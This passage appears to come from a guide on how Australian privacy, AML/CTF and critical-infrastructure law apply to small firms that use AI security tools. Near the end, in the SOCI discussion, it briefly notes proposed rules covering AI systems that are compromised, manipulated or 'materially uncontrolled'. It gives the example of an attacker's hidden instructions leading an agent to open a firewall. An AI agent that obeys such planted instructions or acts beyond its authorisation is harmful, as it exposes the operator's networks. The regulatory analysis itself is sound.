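The OAIC's *Privacy guidance for reporting entities under the AML/CTF Act* (2026), updated in August, reaches the same conclusion. It uses the example of Real Houses Australia, an imaginary estate agency with turnover of $1.1 million. The agency must follow the Privacy Act when it checks customers' identities or vets staff for anti-money-laundering purposes, but not in unrelated work. Its privacy policy only has to describe the handling of personal information that the Act covers.

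The two views lead to similar results in practice. The OAIC says that if a real estate agency collects customer details both to sell a house and to meet its anti-money-laundering duties, the Act applies to those details. Much of a conveyancer's client file will also serve both purposes. An AI security tool that scans the conveyancer's whole mailbox will process the passports and driver's licences in it. Unless the firm keeps that material somewhere the tool can't reach, it is simpler to treat the whole mailbox as covered by the Act.

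The firm can also limit what a thief could steal from its mailbox by deleting scans of identity documents it no longer needs. Anti-money-laundering law doesn't require it to keep scans collected under the new rules. The OAIC wants firms to record the details they need, such as the document's type and number, and take reasonable steps to destroy the scan once they have no further use for it.

### Does using AI end the exemption?

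Some advice for owners is wrong about the exemption. *Privacy Act Reform* (2026), an online article for small businesses, says the exemption "is gone", but the OAIC's more recent guidance, from August, still describes businesses with turnover of $3 million or less as generally outside the Act.

A firm doesn't lose the exemption by using AI, so installing an AI email filter doesn't change whether a café is exempt. Sections 6D and 6E don't mention AI, and none of the 15 questions in the OAIC's checklist for small businesses is about it.

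However, the terms on which a firm gets an AI tool could bring it under the Act. Suppose a supplier offers a half-price plan to firms that let it train its models on their customers' records. A firm that accepted would be disclosing personal information for a discount, and the OAIC counts a concession or subsidy as a benefit. That looks like trading in personal information, which could bring the whole firm under the Act if the customers had not consented.

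Paying the normal price for a tool that uses the data only to protect the firm is different, because the firm is buying the service with money. Free chatbots are harder to classify. If the company behind a chatbot trains on what people type, one could argue that the firm is trading its customers' information for the service. That argument may fail, because the company would probably offer the same free service to someone who typed in no personal information. An owner can mostly avoid the question by turning off training in the settings and leaving out customers' names.

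The exemption also belongs only to the small firm. An AI supplier with turnover above $3 million can't borrow it from a customer.

### Employee records

The employee records exemption matters mainly to firms that the Act covers. Under section 7B, the APPs don't apply to how a private employer handles its records about a current or former employee, as long as the handling is directly related to the employment relationship. These records can include pay, leave, performance and health details. A separate rule still applies to tax file numbers.

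The employee records exemption doesn't cover a firm's records about contractors, unsuccessful job applicants or another firm's staff, because they are not the firm's employees. If the Act covered the bookkeeping practice, the practice could rely on the exemption for its own payroll officer's file but not for the payroll files it keeps for clients.

It is less clear whether the employee records exemption covers security logs. The record of the payroll officer's 2.14 am login is information about an employee, and using it to decide whether the officer broke a workplace rule would be closely tied to employment. Sending it to an AI supplier to find out whether a thief has the password has more to do with protecting the network. A firm covered by the Act would be unwise to assume that the exemption applies to everything its security tool collects about staff.

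### Can someone sue an exempt firm?

Since June 2025 an individual has been able to sue over a serious invasion of privacy. Parliament created this right, a statutory tort, in the *Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024*. QLS Proctor, the Queensland Law Society's magazine, sets out what the person suing has to prove:

- the defendant intruded on the person's seclusion or misused information relating to them
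- someone in their position would reasonably have expected privacy
- the invasion was intentional or reckless
- it was serious
- the public interest in protecting their privacy outweighs any competing public interest.

The person doesn't have to prove any damage, according to the law firm MinterEllison's *Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy comes into force*.

An exempt firm can still be sued under the privacy tort. MinterEllison explains that although the tort is in the Privacy Act, it isn't limited to businesses that must follow the APPs. Coleman Greig, another law firm, reports that the risk to small businesses was among the concerns raised with a Senate committee before the bill passed. Most of the concerns about the tort did not change the drafting.

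The fault requirement protects small firms much more than their size does. Mondaq's *Serious invasion of privacy and small business* takes its definition of recklessness from the Criminal Code, under which a person is reckless if they know of a substantial risk and take it when doing so is unjustifiable given what they know. Most leaks from small firms don't meet that definition. An owner who emails a spreadsheet to the wrong client, never notices that an AI tool shares data by default, or reads "low risk, likely travel" and takes no further action has been careless. Carelessness doesn't meet the fault requirement, even if the consequences are serious.

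A claim against a firm over stolen data is also difficult because the defendant must have invaded the person's privacy, and when a thief copies a mailbox, the obvious invader is the thief. The person suing would have to show that the firm itself misused the information.

A small firm is at more risk when it does something deliberately. An owner could well be reckless if the IT provider warns them in writing that anyone on the internet can open the link to the clients' payroll files, and they keep sharing files that way because clients find it convenient. An owner who uses a security tool to read an employee's private messages out of curiosity has acted intentionally. The employee records exemption may not help that owner, because it is an exemption from the APPs, and the employee can win without proving a breach of the APPs.

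The early cases offer little guidance on accidental leaks. The Association of Corporate Counsel reports that two plaintiffs sued soon after the tort began, and one of those cases was against The Herald and Weekly Times, a newspaper company, which publishes information deliberately.

### Four firms with the same email filter

Suppose four firms install the same AI email filter. None of them sells personal information, works for a federal agency or has a larger related company.

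| Firm | Turnover last financial year | Does the Privacy Act apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Café | $900,000 | No, except to tax file numbers |
| Physiotherapist | $250,000 | Yes |
| Two-person conveyancer | $400,000 | Yes, for information connected with its anti-money-laundering duties |
| Online shop | $3.4 million | Yes |

The Act doesn't cover a café just because it holds the details of 2,000 loyalty program members. It would apply if the café swapped that list with the gym next door without the members' consent.

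The physiotherapist has less than a third of the café's turnover but far heavier duties under the Privacy Act. The Act covers the whole practice because it provides a health service and holds patients' health information, so it applies to an email about an invoice as well as one about a patient's knee.

The Act applies to the conveyancer's identity checks and to client details it uses for both the sale and its anti-money-laundering duties. The Act probably doesn't cover the details of someone who asks for a quote through the website but never becomes a client, if the firm did no checks on that person. The firm can't expect the filter to separate messages the Act covers from those it doesn't.

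If the shop's turnover was $2.7 million last financial year and is heading for $3.4 million this year, it remains exempt until 30 June. The Act covers it from 1 July, and will still cover it even if sales drop back to $2.7 million the year after.

### What the draft Bill would change

The government had earlier agreed in principle to remove the small business exemption, but the Attorney-General's Department's draft *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* would leave the $3 million test as it is. The law firm Maddocks lists changes to the small business and employee records exemptions among the omissions from the reform package.

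The draft would, however, rewrite the trading exception, which could bring in firms that don't think of themselves as trading personal information. Under the draft, a business trades personal information if it discloses the information for money or other consideration, or for direct marketing. The department's consultation paper, *Privacy Reform* (2026), says the government intends the direct marketing part to be broad, and gives the example of cookies and pixels in automated advertising. A pixel is code on a web page that sends an advertising company information about what visitors do. If the café had one on its online ordering page, it might lose the exemption for the whole business, even if it never sold a customer list.

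The café could still avoid this by getting its customers' consent. The draft keeps that option but makes consent harder to obtain, since it would have to be voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. The consultation paper warns that a pre-ticked box probably wouldn't be enough.

The new definition also appears to have a drafting problem, because it covers disclosures by an "organisation", which section 6C of the current Act defines to exclude small business operators. On a literal reading, an exempt firm that sold its customer list would not be trading it and would keep the exemption, while a small firm that bought a list from a larger business could lose the exemption. The government can't intend this, and it can correct the wording before it introduces a bill.

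Submissions on the draft closed on 18 September 2026, and the Attorney-General's Department says it is subject to further consideration by government. The draft doesn't yet give start dates. A small firm doesn't have to act on it yet, but whoever built the firm's website can probably say in a few minutes whether the site has any advertising pixels.

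## What personal information may a firm give to an AI security tool?

A firm that the Privacy Act covers can generally let an AI security tool read personal information, even the contents of its mailboxes, if the tool needs the information to protect the firm and the supplier can't use it for its own purposes. The APPs set conditions on each step of handling the information, from what the firm tells people to when it deletes the data, but the Act doesn't list approved tools or forbidden data.

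The main official advice is the OAIC's *Guidance on privacy and the use of commercially available AI products* (October 2024). It isn't binding, but the OAIC enforces the Act, so its reading of the APPs matters.

Suppose the bookkeeping practice's turnover passed $3 million last year, so the Act now covers the whole business. The practice runs an online portal where its clients' staff upload timesheets. Its AI security tool reads four kinds of data.

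| What the tool reads | What may be in it | What needs most care |
|---|---|---|
| Login logs | Names, times, locations, devices | Wrong guesses about who logged in and why |
| Email text | Almost anything, including why someone is on sick leave | Whether the supplier can reuse it |
| Attachments | Payroll files, passports, tax file numbers | Whether the tool needs to open them, and how long copies last |
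| Staff behaviour | Websites visited, files opened, hours worked | Notice to staff, and state surveillance law |

Health information is "sensitive information" under the Act, so stricter rules apply to it. A separate rule limits the use and disclosure of tax file numbers to purposes such as tax and superannuation. Nobody at the practice should paste a tax file number into a chatbot.

### What the firm has to tell people

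APP 1 requires a clear and current privacy policy. APP 5 requires a firm to take reasonable steps to tell people certain things, usually in a short notice, when it collects their information. The OAIC wants both the policy and the notice to mention AI. If the AI's developer has access to personal information that passes through the system, the notice should also say so.

The practice could do this with two sentences in the letter each new client signs: "We use an AI security service to scan our email and login records for signs of attack. The supplier processes this information in Australia and Singapore." A stranger who emails the practice won't have seen the letter, but APP 5 only requires steps that are reasonable in the circumstances. A link to the privacy policy in the practice's email signature would be a sensible step.

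### A guess about someone counts as collecting information

When an AI generates or infers something about an identifiable person, the OAIC treats that as a new collection of personal information, even if the inference is false. Under APP 3, the collection must be reasonably necessary for the firm's activities and use lawful and fair means, and it must be unreasonable or impracticable to get the information directly from the person.

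Suppose a client's office manager appears to log in to the portal from overseas, and the tool rates the login as risky. The practice can ring the manager about one alert but can't ring everyone who logs in, and a message sent to a stolen account would reach the thief. A risk score should therefore pass the test.

The practice probably couldn't justify using an email about a hospital booking to infer that the manager is overseas for medical treatment. It doesn't need to know that to judge the login, and inferring health information usually requires the person's consent. If an AI produces information that the firm wasn't allowed to collect, the OAIC says the firm has to destroy or de-identify it. A small firm can't check every summary for such information, but it can often choose what the tool covers. A tool that needs only the sender, links and attachments to catch phishing shouldn't also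 summarise everyone's correspondence.

### Is security a permitted purpose?

Under APP 6, a firm may use or disclose personal information for the primary purpose, which is the purpose for which the firm collected it. The firm needs an exception for any other purpose. The most useful exceptions are consent and reasonable expectation. The second applies if the person would reasonably expect the firm to use or disclose the information for the other purpose, and that purpose is related to the primary purpose, or directly related if the information is sensitive.

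The practice collected payroll details to run payrolls, not to detect threats. But the OAIC distinguishes AI that helps with the primary purpose from purposes that are about AI itself, such as training a model. Scanning the payroll mailbox for intruders fits the first description fairly well. The Act also requires the practice to protect those details, so a client would reasonably expect it to do so.

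Training an AI model on personal information is much harder to justify. The OAIC thinks a firm will often struggle to show that people expected this use, and it reads ambiguous purposes narrowly. It advises a firm in doubt to get consent or offer a real chance to opt out. For the practice, that would mean contacting every employee of every client, so its only practical choice is a supplier that doesn't train on customers' data.

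Even when a secondary purpose is permitted, the firm may give the tool only the minimum information needed for it. An owner who wants a second opinion on an alert can write that "an employee's account logged in from Romania at 2.14 am with the correct password", which works as well as a description that includes the employee's name, email address and internet address.

### When sending data to a supplier is a disclosure

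According to the OAIC, a firm that puts personal information into an AI system "uses" it if the information stays within the firm's control, and "discloses" it if the firm makes it accessible to outsiders and releases it from its effective control.

The OAIC gives one example of disclosing personal information and one of only using it. If staff at an insurance company paste a customer's claim, including health details, into a public chatbot and ask whether to accept it, the company has disclosed the claim to the chatbot's owners. But a firm that runs customer data through its own AI system is only using the data, provided that protections stop anyone outside the firm, including the developer, from seeing it.

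Most AI security services are somewhere between the two, because the data goes to the supplier's computers but under a contract. The OAIC's general guidelines on the APPs accept that storing data with a cloud provider can be a use if a binding contract limits the provider to that job, binds its subcontractors and leaves the customer in effective control. An AI security service does more than store data, so the comparison isn't perfect. If the supplier's engineers can read the practice's emails to improve their product, it would be hard to argue that the practice is still in control.

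| | Free chatbot that may train on inputs | Business service whose contract rules out training |
|---|---|---|
| Use or disclosure? | Disclosure | Possibly a use, if the firm keeps effective control |
| Whose purposes does the data serve? | The firm's and the chatbot company's | The firm's, if the contract says so |
| Can the firm get the data deleted? | Perhaps not, once a model has trained on it | Yes, if the contract requires deletion |
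| Suitable for client data? | No | Yes, after checking the terms |

The OAIC recommends, as best practice, that firms keep personal information out of public chatbots. Turning off training on the firm's inputs removes the worst problem, but the provider still receives the information and has promised the firm very little.

Even a supplier that promises not to train on the firm's data may keep prompts for a time to check for abuse, let its support staff read them, or pass them to the company whose model it uses. The OAIC also warns that some products have interfaces with search engines that send what a user types to a third party. The owner should look for a setting that turns this off. If there isn't one, staff need a clear rule about what they may enter, backed by training and occasional checks.

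### The flood victims' spreadsheet

Between 12 and 15 March 2025, a temporary worker at the NSW Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet to ChatGPT without authorisation. The spreadsheet had 10 columns and more than 12,000 rows, and came from a program that helps owners of flood-prone homes in northern New South Wales. ASD's small-business guide almost certainly describes this breach, though it doesn't name the organisation.

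The public learned of the upload months later, on a public holiday. At the time, iTnews' *NSW gov contractor uploaded Excel spreadsheet of flood victims' data to ChatGPT* gave an estimate of up to 3,000 people affected. The NSW Reconstruction Authority's *Resilient Homes Program data breach* puts the number at 2,031, based on a later forensic analysis. The spreadsheet included names, addresses, dates of birth and some health information, but no tax file, passport, Medicare or driver's licence numbers. The authority has found no evidence that a third party obtained the data.

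The NSW Reconstruction Authority first called the uploader a "former contractor" and later a "former temporary employee". The label makes little difference to the people whose details were in the spreadsheet. The Authority reported the breach under NSW privacy law, so the case isn't a ruling on how the APPs apply to a private firm.

The incident is still a useful warning because one person with access to a large file and a convenient tool could cause it without hacking anything. An independent review found weaknesses in governance, training and data security, and the authority has since limited manual downloads from its core systems and blocked uploads of personal information to AI tools. A ten-person firm may not be able to block uploads, but it can usually restrict who can export the whole client list. It can also give staff an approved AI tool, since those without one are likely to find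 their own.

### Suppliers overseas

APP 8 applies when a firm discloses personal information to someone overseas. The firm must first take reasonable steps to ensure that the recipient won't breach the APPs. In most cases, section 16C of the Act then makes the firm responsible for the recipient's actions as if they were its own. If the practice discloses payroll files to an AI supplier in the United States and the supplier handles them carelessly, the practice may have breached the Act even if it chose the supplier with care.

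The exceptions include one for countries whose law protects information in a substantially similar way and one for people who consent after the firm tells them they will lose this protection. Neither is much help to a firm that has no lawyer to compare privacy laws and would need consent from the hundreds of people whose details are in its inbox.

Choosing an Australian data centre reduces the risk of disclosing personal information overseas but does not always remove it. If a support team in another country can open data stored in Sydney, that may still be an overseas disclosure. A firm should ask where the supplier's staff and subcontractors are, as well as where its servers are. The firm must also state in its privacy policy whether it is likely to disclose personal information overseas and, if practicable, to which countries.

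If the arrangement is a use rather than a disclosure, APP 8 doesn't apply, but the firm still holds the information and remains responsible for its security.

### Accuracy

APP 10 requires a firm to take reasonable steps to ensure that the personal information it collects, uses or discloses is accurate, up to date and complete. It doesn't require every AI output to be right. The OAIC accepts that a firm can use an output as a guess in a low-risk context, as long as its processes allow for the guess being wrong and its records don't present the guess as fact.

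The practice should therefore record what the tool reported and whether anyone has checked it. An entry such as "The security tool rated this login high risk on 14 March; not yet checked" is accurate even if the tool was wrong. If a client's file instead says "Office manager's account compromised", that statement about a person's account may be false, and someone may act on it a year later. The record should also name the tool and the data behind the rating.

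An AI tool's findings need more checking when the consequences are more serious. The OAIC says a person should be responsible for verifying personal information obtained through AI and should be able to overturn decisions. Before the practice tells a client that one of its employees has been stealing data, someone should read the original logs, preferably someone with the expertise to interpret them.

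### Security and deletion

APP 11 requires reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access. In the Australian Clinical Labs case, which followed a cyber attack on a pathology company, the Federal Court considered what steps are reasonable.

An AI security tool can be one of those steps, but it also adds another place where information can leak. If a tool has access to every mailbox, an attacker who takes it over can read all the firm's email. The OAIC suggests searching for a product's past security incidents and asking how the supplier detects attacks. It considers a system on the firm's own premises better for privacy than a cloud service, but few small firms could run one well, and a neglected server may be less secure than a good cloud provider.

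A firm must take reasonable steps to destroy or de-identify personal information once it no longer needs it for any purpose the APPs permit, unless another law requires the firm to keep it. But firms also have a reason to keep security records, because investigators may need old logs to work out when a thief first got in. The practice could reasonably keep login logs for a year and delete AI summaries of ordinary emails after a month, though these periods aren't legal limits. The firm should be able to explain the periods it picks, and should check that the supplier deletes its copies too.

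If information does leak through the tool, the firm may also have to notify the OAIC and the people affected.

### Monitoring staff

State and territory surveillance laws limit how employers monitor staff, even when the employee records exemption applies. Those laws have no $3 million turnover threshold, so a café outside the Privacy Act may still have to comply.

New South Wales has some of the most detailed rules. Its *Workplace Surveillance Act 2005* treats software that monitors or records employees' computer use, including their emails and web browsing, as computer surveillance. An employer generally has to give staff written notice at least 14 days before the surveillance starts, and give new employees notice before they start work. The notice must include the kind of surveillance, how the employer will carry it out, when it will start, and whether it will be continuous or intermittent.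 The employer also needs a policy on computer surveillance that staff have been told about and can be expected to understand. Secret monitoring requires an authority from a magistrate.

Under the same Act, an employer that blocks an email to or from an employee usually has to tell the employee, unless it reasonably regarded the message as spam or thought the message might damage the system. This exception covers an AI filter that stops malware, but it may not cover one that holds back a message because the employee seems disgruntled.

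The Australian Capital Territory also requires notice of workplace surveillance. Elsewhere, employers are mostly subject to general laws on listening, optical, tracking or data surveillance devices, and these laws vary a good deal. A firm with staff in several states could follow the New South Wales notice rules everywhere and ask a lawyer about anything more intrusive, such as recording calls or tracking phones.

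A security tool can easily become a way to measure productivity. If the practice told staff that it monitors logins to catch intruders, it should revise its notice and policy before using the same logs to see who takes long lunches.

### The automated-decision rule that starts on 10 December 2026

From 10 December 2026, a firm that the Privacy Act covers must disclose certain automated decisions in its privacy policy. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* sets out three conditions, all of which must be met:

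- the firm has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something substantially and directly related to making one
- the decision could reasonably be expected to significantly affect a person's rights or interests
- the program uses personal information about that person.

The rule covers much more than AI. A September fact sheet from the OAIC counts ordinary rule-based software, and even spreadsheets with automated formulas, as computer programs. The rule can still apply when a person gives the final sign-off. HopgoodGanim Lawyers explain that this depends on how far the person relies on the program's output and whether they can override it. An owner who approves every recommendation out of habit is therefore likely to be covered.

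The rule applies to decisions made from 10 December, regardless of when the firm set up the system or collected the information, according to the OAIC's *APP Guidelines APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025).

Suppose the practice's tool locks the office manager's portal account after the overseas login. The tool used personal information to make that decision. The practice chose the tool and turned on automatic locking, so it has probably "arranged for" the decision, even though another company wrote the software.

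Whether a lock's effect is significant depends on what the account is for. The Act's examples include decisions that affect someone's rights under a contract or their access to a significant service. A 20-minute lock that the manager can lift with a phone code would rarely qualify. A weekend-long lock that stops 30 people being paid might qualify, and so might an online shop's permanent ban on a customer with $400 in store credit. The test is what could reasonably be expected, so the practice should consider what its locks could do.

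The tool might flag one of the practice's employees as an "insider threat" because they downloaded 600 files on a Sunday. The flag isn't itself a decision to suspend the employee, but if the owner suspends them mainly because of it, the tool has done something substantially and directly related to that decision. If the owner only rings the employee about the flag and learns that they were preparing for an audit, there has been no significant effect.

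This second case is less certain, because a private employer could argue that the employee records exemption covers both the suspension and the log it was based on. HopgoodGanim Lawyers give software that assesses employees' performance as an example of what the rule may cover. Adding a sentence to the privacy policy costs much less than arguing about the exemption.

The policy has to describe the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes alone, and the kinds it substantially helps a person to make. The practice could write: "Our security software analyses login times, locations, devices and file activity. It can lock accounts automatically. It also produces risk ratings that we use when deciding whether to suspend someone's access." A firm doesn't generally have to explain the technical workings, so the policy can leave out details that thieves could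 exploit, such as the score that triggers a lock.

The rule doesn't ban automated decisions or give anyone a general right to have a person review them. A customer locked out by mistake may learn from the policy that software did it, but the rule doesn't require the firm to restore the account.

Some borderline cases will stay uncertain for a while. In May, the OAIC consulted on the meaning of "arranged for", among other questions, in its *ADM Issues Paper* (2026). On 30 September, it announced further material in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

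### What the OAIC can do about a breach

The OAIC used to have few options between a warning and a major court case. The 2024 amendments added lower levels of penalty, and notices that the Privacy Commissioner can issue without going to court, according to McCullough Robertson's *Privacy enforcement in Australia* (2025).

| Type of breach | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Serious interference with privacy, by a company | The greatest of $50 million, three times the benefit gained, or 30% of adjusted turnover |
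| Interference with privacy that isn't serious | 2,000 penalty units ($660,000) |
| Certain specific breaches, such as a deficient privacy policy | $66,000 or $330,000, depending on the source |

The first row comes from ADMA's *Privacy series changing regulator enforcement powers* and the second from the OAIC. The National Law Review mentions penalties of up to $66,000 relating to privacy policies, while DMAW Lawyers' *OAIC's privacy compliance sweep* gives $330,000 for companies. The figures probably differ because a court can generally fine a company up to five times the maximum for an individual. The same multiplier would raise the second row to $3.3 million for a company. The value of a penalty unit rises with inflation, so the dollar amounts go out of date quickly.

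These are maximums, and a small firm with an outdated policy is very unlikely to face penalties near the top of the table. The lower levels matter more because they are easier to apply. *Your privacy policy is now a penalty exposure* (Neely, 2026) notes that a firm can receive an infringement notice for a policy that lacks required content, even if nobody has complained or suffered harm. This breach is easy to find because anyone can read a privacy policy online.

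In January 2026 the OAIC began its first sweep of privacy policies. It covered about 60 businesses in six sectors that collect information in person: rental and property, pharmacies, licensed venues, car rental, car dealerships, and pawnbrokers and second-hand dealers. Neely reports that the Privacy Commissioner found a significant proportion of them non-compliant.

On 3 December the OAIC (2026) announced that it had issued infringement and compliance notices for the first time. A compliance notice requires a firm to fix a problem, and ignoring one can lead to an infringement notice, as the OAIC's *Chapter 8 infringement notices* explains. *Privacy crackdown puts handling of tenant data under scrutiny* (Crotty, 2026) reports that the use of the new powers is a warning to the rental sector about how agencies collect and store personal information. Many estate agencies are small, and some came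 under the Act only in July, through the anti-money-laundering changes.

### What the 2026 draft privacy Bill would change

The draft privacy Bill would add a "fair and reasonable" test to the handling of personal information. *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age* (Attorney-General's portfolio, 2026) presents the test as a way to stop companies collecting more than they need or using information for purposes people would never expect. At present, a firm can justify many uses of personal information by describing its purposes broadly in a notice. Relying on a clause that lets an AI supplier "improve its services" with clients' payroll files would be much riskier under the new test.

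Ordinary security monitoring, such as scanning incoming email for malware, should count as fair because most people would want a bookkeeper to do it. Reading employees' private messages to predict who might resign would be difficult to defend as fair.

The draft would also treat using AI to infer personal information as collecting it. The OAIC already reads the current Act this way, so a firm that follows its guidance would have little to change. But a supplier that disagrees could no longer dismiss this reading as a regulator's opinion. The proposed right to erasure targets large digital platforms such as social media and search services, so it should have little direct effect on small firms.

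The biggest change for AI tools may be a distinction between controllers and processors, which European privacy law already makes. Broadly, a controller decides what happens to personal information, and a processor handles it on the controller's written instructions. The current Act doesn't make this distinction, so if it covers both the practice and its AI supplier, each has to meet the APPs for the information it holds. They may also disagree about whether the practice used that information or disclosed it.

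With the split, the practice would usually be the controller of its own mailboxes and the supplier its processor. The practice would clearly be responsible for most decisions about purpose, notice and retention. The Privacy Act Review, which recommended the split in its 2023 report, expected processors to keep a direct duty to secure information. A supplier would still be answerable for its own poor security, but a client who objected to the scanning itself would have to raise that with the practice.

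A firm paying $40 a month accepts whatever terms the supplier has written, and those terms would become the firm's "written instructions", even though the arrangement assumes that the controller gives the instructions. The owner would need to check the terms for anything that lets the supplier act for its own purposes. A supplier that trained its own models on the practice's emails would be going beyond a processor's role, and would probably be a controller for that training.

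The practice could also be a processor, because it runs payrolls on its clients' instructions. Some clients might then want to approve the AI tool before it reads their employees' files, and a practice with 60 clients could receive 60 slightly different sets of instructions. Sending every client the same one-page description of the tool would avoid most of the work of handling those differences.

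The draft also includes a 72-hour limit for reporting data breaches. The draft may change before the government introduces a bill, and the Attorney-General's Department gives no date for the bill on its consultation page. A firm signing a three-year contract with an AI supplier could ask for a clause requiring both sides to update their privacy terms if the law changes.

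## When do critical-infrastructure and supply-chain rules reach a small firm?

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 (SOCI Act) has no small business exemption, but it binds few small firms directly. It regulates whoever is responsible for particular assets, such as a large water network or a hospital with an intensive care unit, and small firms rarely own assets like these. The rules usually affect them as suppliers, through the security clauses in a customer's contract.

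### How the SOCI Act works

The Act names 11 sectors: communications, data storage or processing, financial services and markets, water and sewerage, energy, health care and medical, higher education and research, food and grocery, transport, space technology, and defence industry. Working in one of them isn't enough to bring a firm under the Act's main duties. A café is in the food and grocery sector and a physiotherapist is in health care, but neither has a "critical infrastructure asset".

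The Act lists 22 classes of these assets, and the minister can add others. The tests in the table come from the Federal Register of Legislation's version of the *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), as in force on 4 June 2026.

| Asset | Main test in the Act |
|---|---|
| Water or sewerage network | One utility runs it, and it serves at least 100,000 water or 100,000 sewerage connections |
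| Electricity network | It serves at least 100,000 customers, unless the rules set another number |
| Hospital | It has a general intensive care unit |
| Public transport network | It can handle at least 5 million passenger journeys a month |
| Telecommunications network | A carrier or carriage service provider owns or operates it and uses it to supply a communications service |
| Defence industry asset | A business supplies it to Defence under a contract, and it is, or enables, a critical defence capability |

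The last two tests have no minimum size, so a regional internet provider with six staff could meet one of them. So could a small workshop that supplies a crucial component directly to Defence. A workshop that sells the same component to a larger defence contractor isn't supplying Defence under a contract, so it would probably fall outside the test. The minister's rules can exclude particular assets and determine which assets each main duty applies to, so a firm that seems to meet a test still needs to check the rules.

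Most of the duties fall on the "responsible entity", which is the licensed utility for a water network and the licence holder for a private hospital. This entity must give the Department of Home Affairs details of the asset for a confidential register, including its location, who operates it and under what arrangements, and must keep those details current.

The responsible entity must also have a written risk management program that identifies hazards that could materially affect the asset, and reduces the risk and the likely damage as far as is reasonably practicable. It must follow the program, review it regularly, keep it up to date, and send the government a board-approved annual report. The maximum penalty for having no program is 200 penalty units ($66,000), or generally five times that for a company. The entity may also have to report cyber incidents.

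### When storing someone else's data is enough

A small technology firm is most likely to come under the Act by storing or processing data for a larger organisation. Under section 12F, a firm becomes a responsible entity in its own right if:

- it provides data storage or processing commercially, and owns or operates the asset that does the work
- it uses that asset wholly or primarily to serve a government body, or the responsible entity for a critical infrastructure asset
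- the service relates to "business critical data"
- it knows all this.

Business critical data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people. It also includes any amount of information needed to operate a critical infrastructure asset.

An "asset" can be a single computer. If a four-person hosting firm keeps one server just for backups of a large gas network's control settings, the wording of the Act could make the firm the responsible entity for that server. If the same backups took up a twentieth of a server that the firm shares among 40 ordinary clients, the firm wouldn't be using the server "wholly or primarily" for the gas company, so the server wouldn't meet the test. A firm that only resells space in a global cloud company's data centre doesn't own the equipment and may not operate it either.

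The bookkeeping practice from the earlier examples could run the payroll for a water utility's 300 employees without meeting the test, because it would hold personal information about far fewer than 20,000 people and the utility doesn't need payroll records to operate its pumps.

A small firm may not know enough about its customer's business to apply the test, so the Act requires the customer to take reasonable steps to tell a commercial supplier that the supplier is storing or processing business critical data. A small firm that receives such a notice should take legal advice, because the notice is good evidence that the firm knows it is handling this data. If the firm already knows by other means, it can't rely on the fact that the customer never told it.

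The government has proposed replacing this test. The Department of Home Affairs' *Streamlining and Modernising the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2026), a consultation paper released in July, argues that suppliers often can't tell whether the Act covers them because the answer depends on facts about their customers. Under the proposal, the Act would cover larger cloud and hosting services, providers with certain government certifications, and shared data centres above a certain electrical capacity, with one megawatt as the starting point for discussion. The minister could also designate a supplier on which government depends. Unless it held one of those certifications, the four-person hosting firm would probably no longer be covered, because its one server uses a tiny fraction of a megawatt.

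### What changed in 2026, and where AI comes in

Stricter rules for risk management programs started on 10 June 2026. They apply to nine classes of asset, including water, electricity, gas, liquid fuel and freight, according to *The enhanced critical infrastructure risk management program* (2026), a summary by the Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC) in Home Affairs. Hospitals and banks aren't included. Existing operators have until 10 June 2027 to cover the new risks in their programs, and until 10 June 2028 for the other measures.

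Two of the new risks concern "advanced, novel and emerging technology". *Australia's Enhanced CIRMP Rules*, an article from the law firm Clayton Utz (Wong, Steenkamp and colleagues, 2026), describes one as the risk of deploying such technology and the other as the risk of someone else using it for hostile purposes. It gives AI as an example. An operator would struggle to argue that an AI agent with power over its network falls outside this category.

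The other new requirements that affect suppliers include:

- assessing each major supplier, including any foreign control over it and its access to the asset
- addressing the risks of remote access from overseas to control systems and business critical data
- using multi-factor authentication that resists phishing, with central logging and monitoring
- separating critical systems from other networks, so that they can run for at least three months while the operator restores everything else.

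The rules also require these operators to meet a higher level of their security framework by June 2028. The Essential Eight is one of the frameworks the rules can adopt under the Act, so it can become part of a utility's legal duties. However, its planned retirement is only months after that deadline.

The Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Critical Infrastructure Risk Management Program)* (2026) lists the amending rules as no longer in force after 7 September 2026. This is almost certainly routine rather than a sign that the government has dropped them. Amending rules normally lapse once their changes are part of the main rules, and the changes themselves continue.

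Further amendments are only proposals. In March 2026 the government tabled an independent review by Jill Slay, which found the Act complex and in places duplicative, with possible gaps in its coverage of AI infrastructure and services. The government accepted all six recommendations in principle. The consultation paper that followed in July mentions AI directly.

At present, whether something counts as a cyber security incident under the Act depends on whether a person had authority for the access or damage. This test is awkward to apply when software does the damage, especially if the operator had authorised the software. The Department of Home Affairs proposes to clarify that an incident can still count if it happens through an AI tool. The definition would also cover cyber-related harm caused by an authorised AI system that someone has compromised or manipulated, or that is "materially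 uncontrolled". It would still exclude ordinary model errors and configuration mistakes.

An uncontrolled agent could be hard to distinguish from an ordinary error. If an attacker's hidden instructions lead an agent to open a firewall, the proposed definition should cover it. If the agent opens the firewall because it misread a request, the operator might call that a configuration mistake, although an attacker could get in just as easily.

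Submissions closed on 31 July, and the Department of Home Affairs' *Consultation on proposed amendments* (2026) gives no date for a bill. The department has separately consulted on new ministerial powers, including powers over high-risk vendors. These could affect a firm if the government comes to distrust its AI supplier.

### How the rules reach suppliers through contracts

A covered operator keeps its legal duties when it outsources its IT, so it asks suppliers to promise whatever it needs to meet those duties. Wong and colleagues expect the stricter rules to require changes to some existing supplier contracts, and advise operators to consider which requirements to pass on to suppliers.

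For banks, insurers and superannuation funds, the pressure comes mainly from their regulator, APRA, whose standard CPS 234 covers information security. When another business, even a small one, manages a bank's information, the bank must assess that business's security capability in proportion to the harm an incident could cause. A five-person marketing agency that holds a credit union's member list should expect a security questionnaire, even though APRA doesn't regulate the agency.

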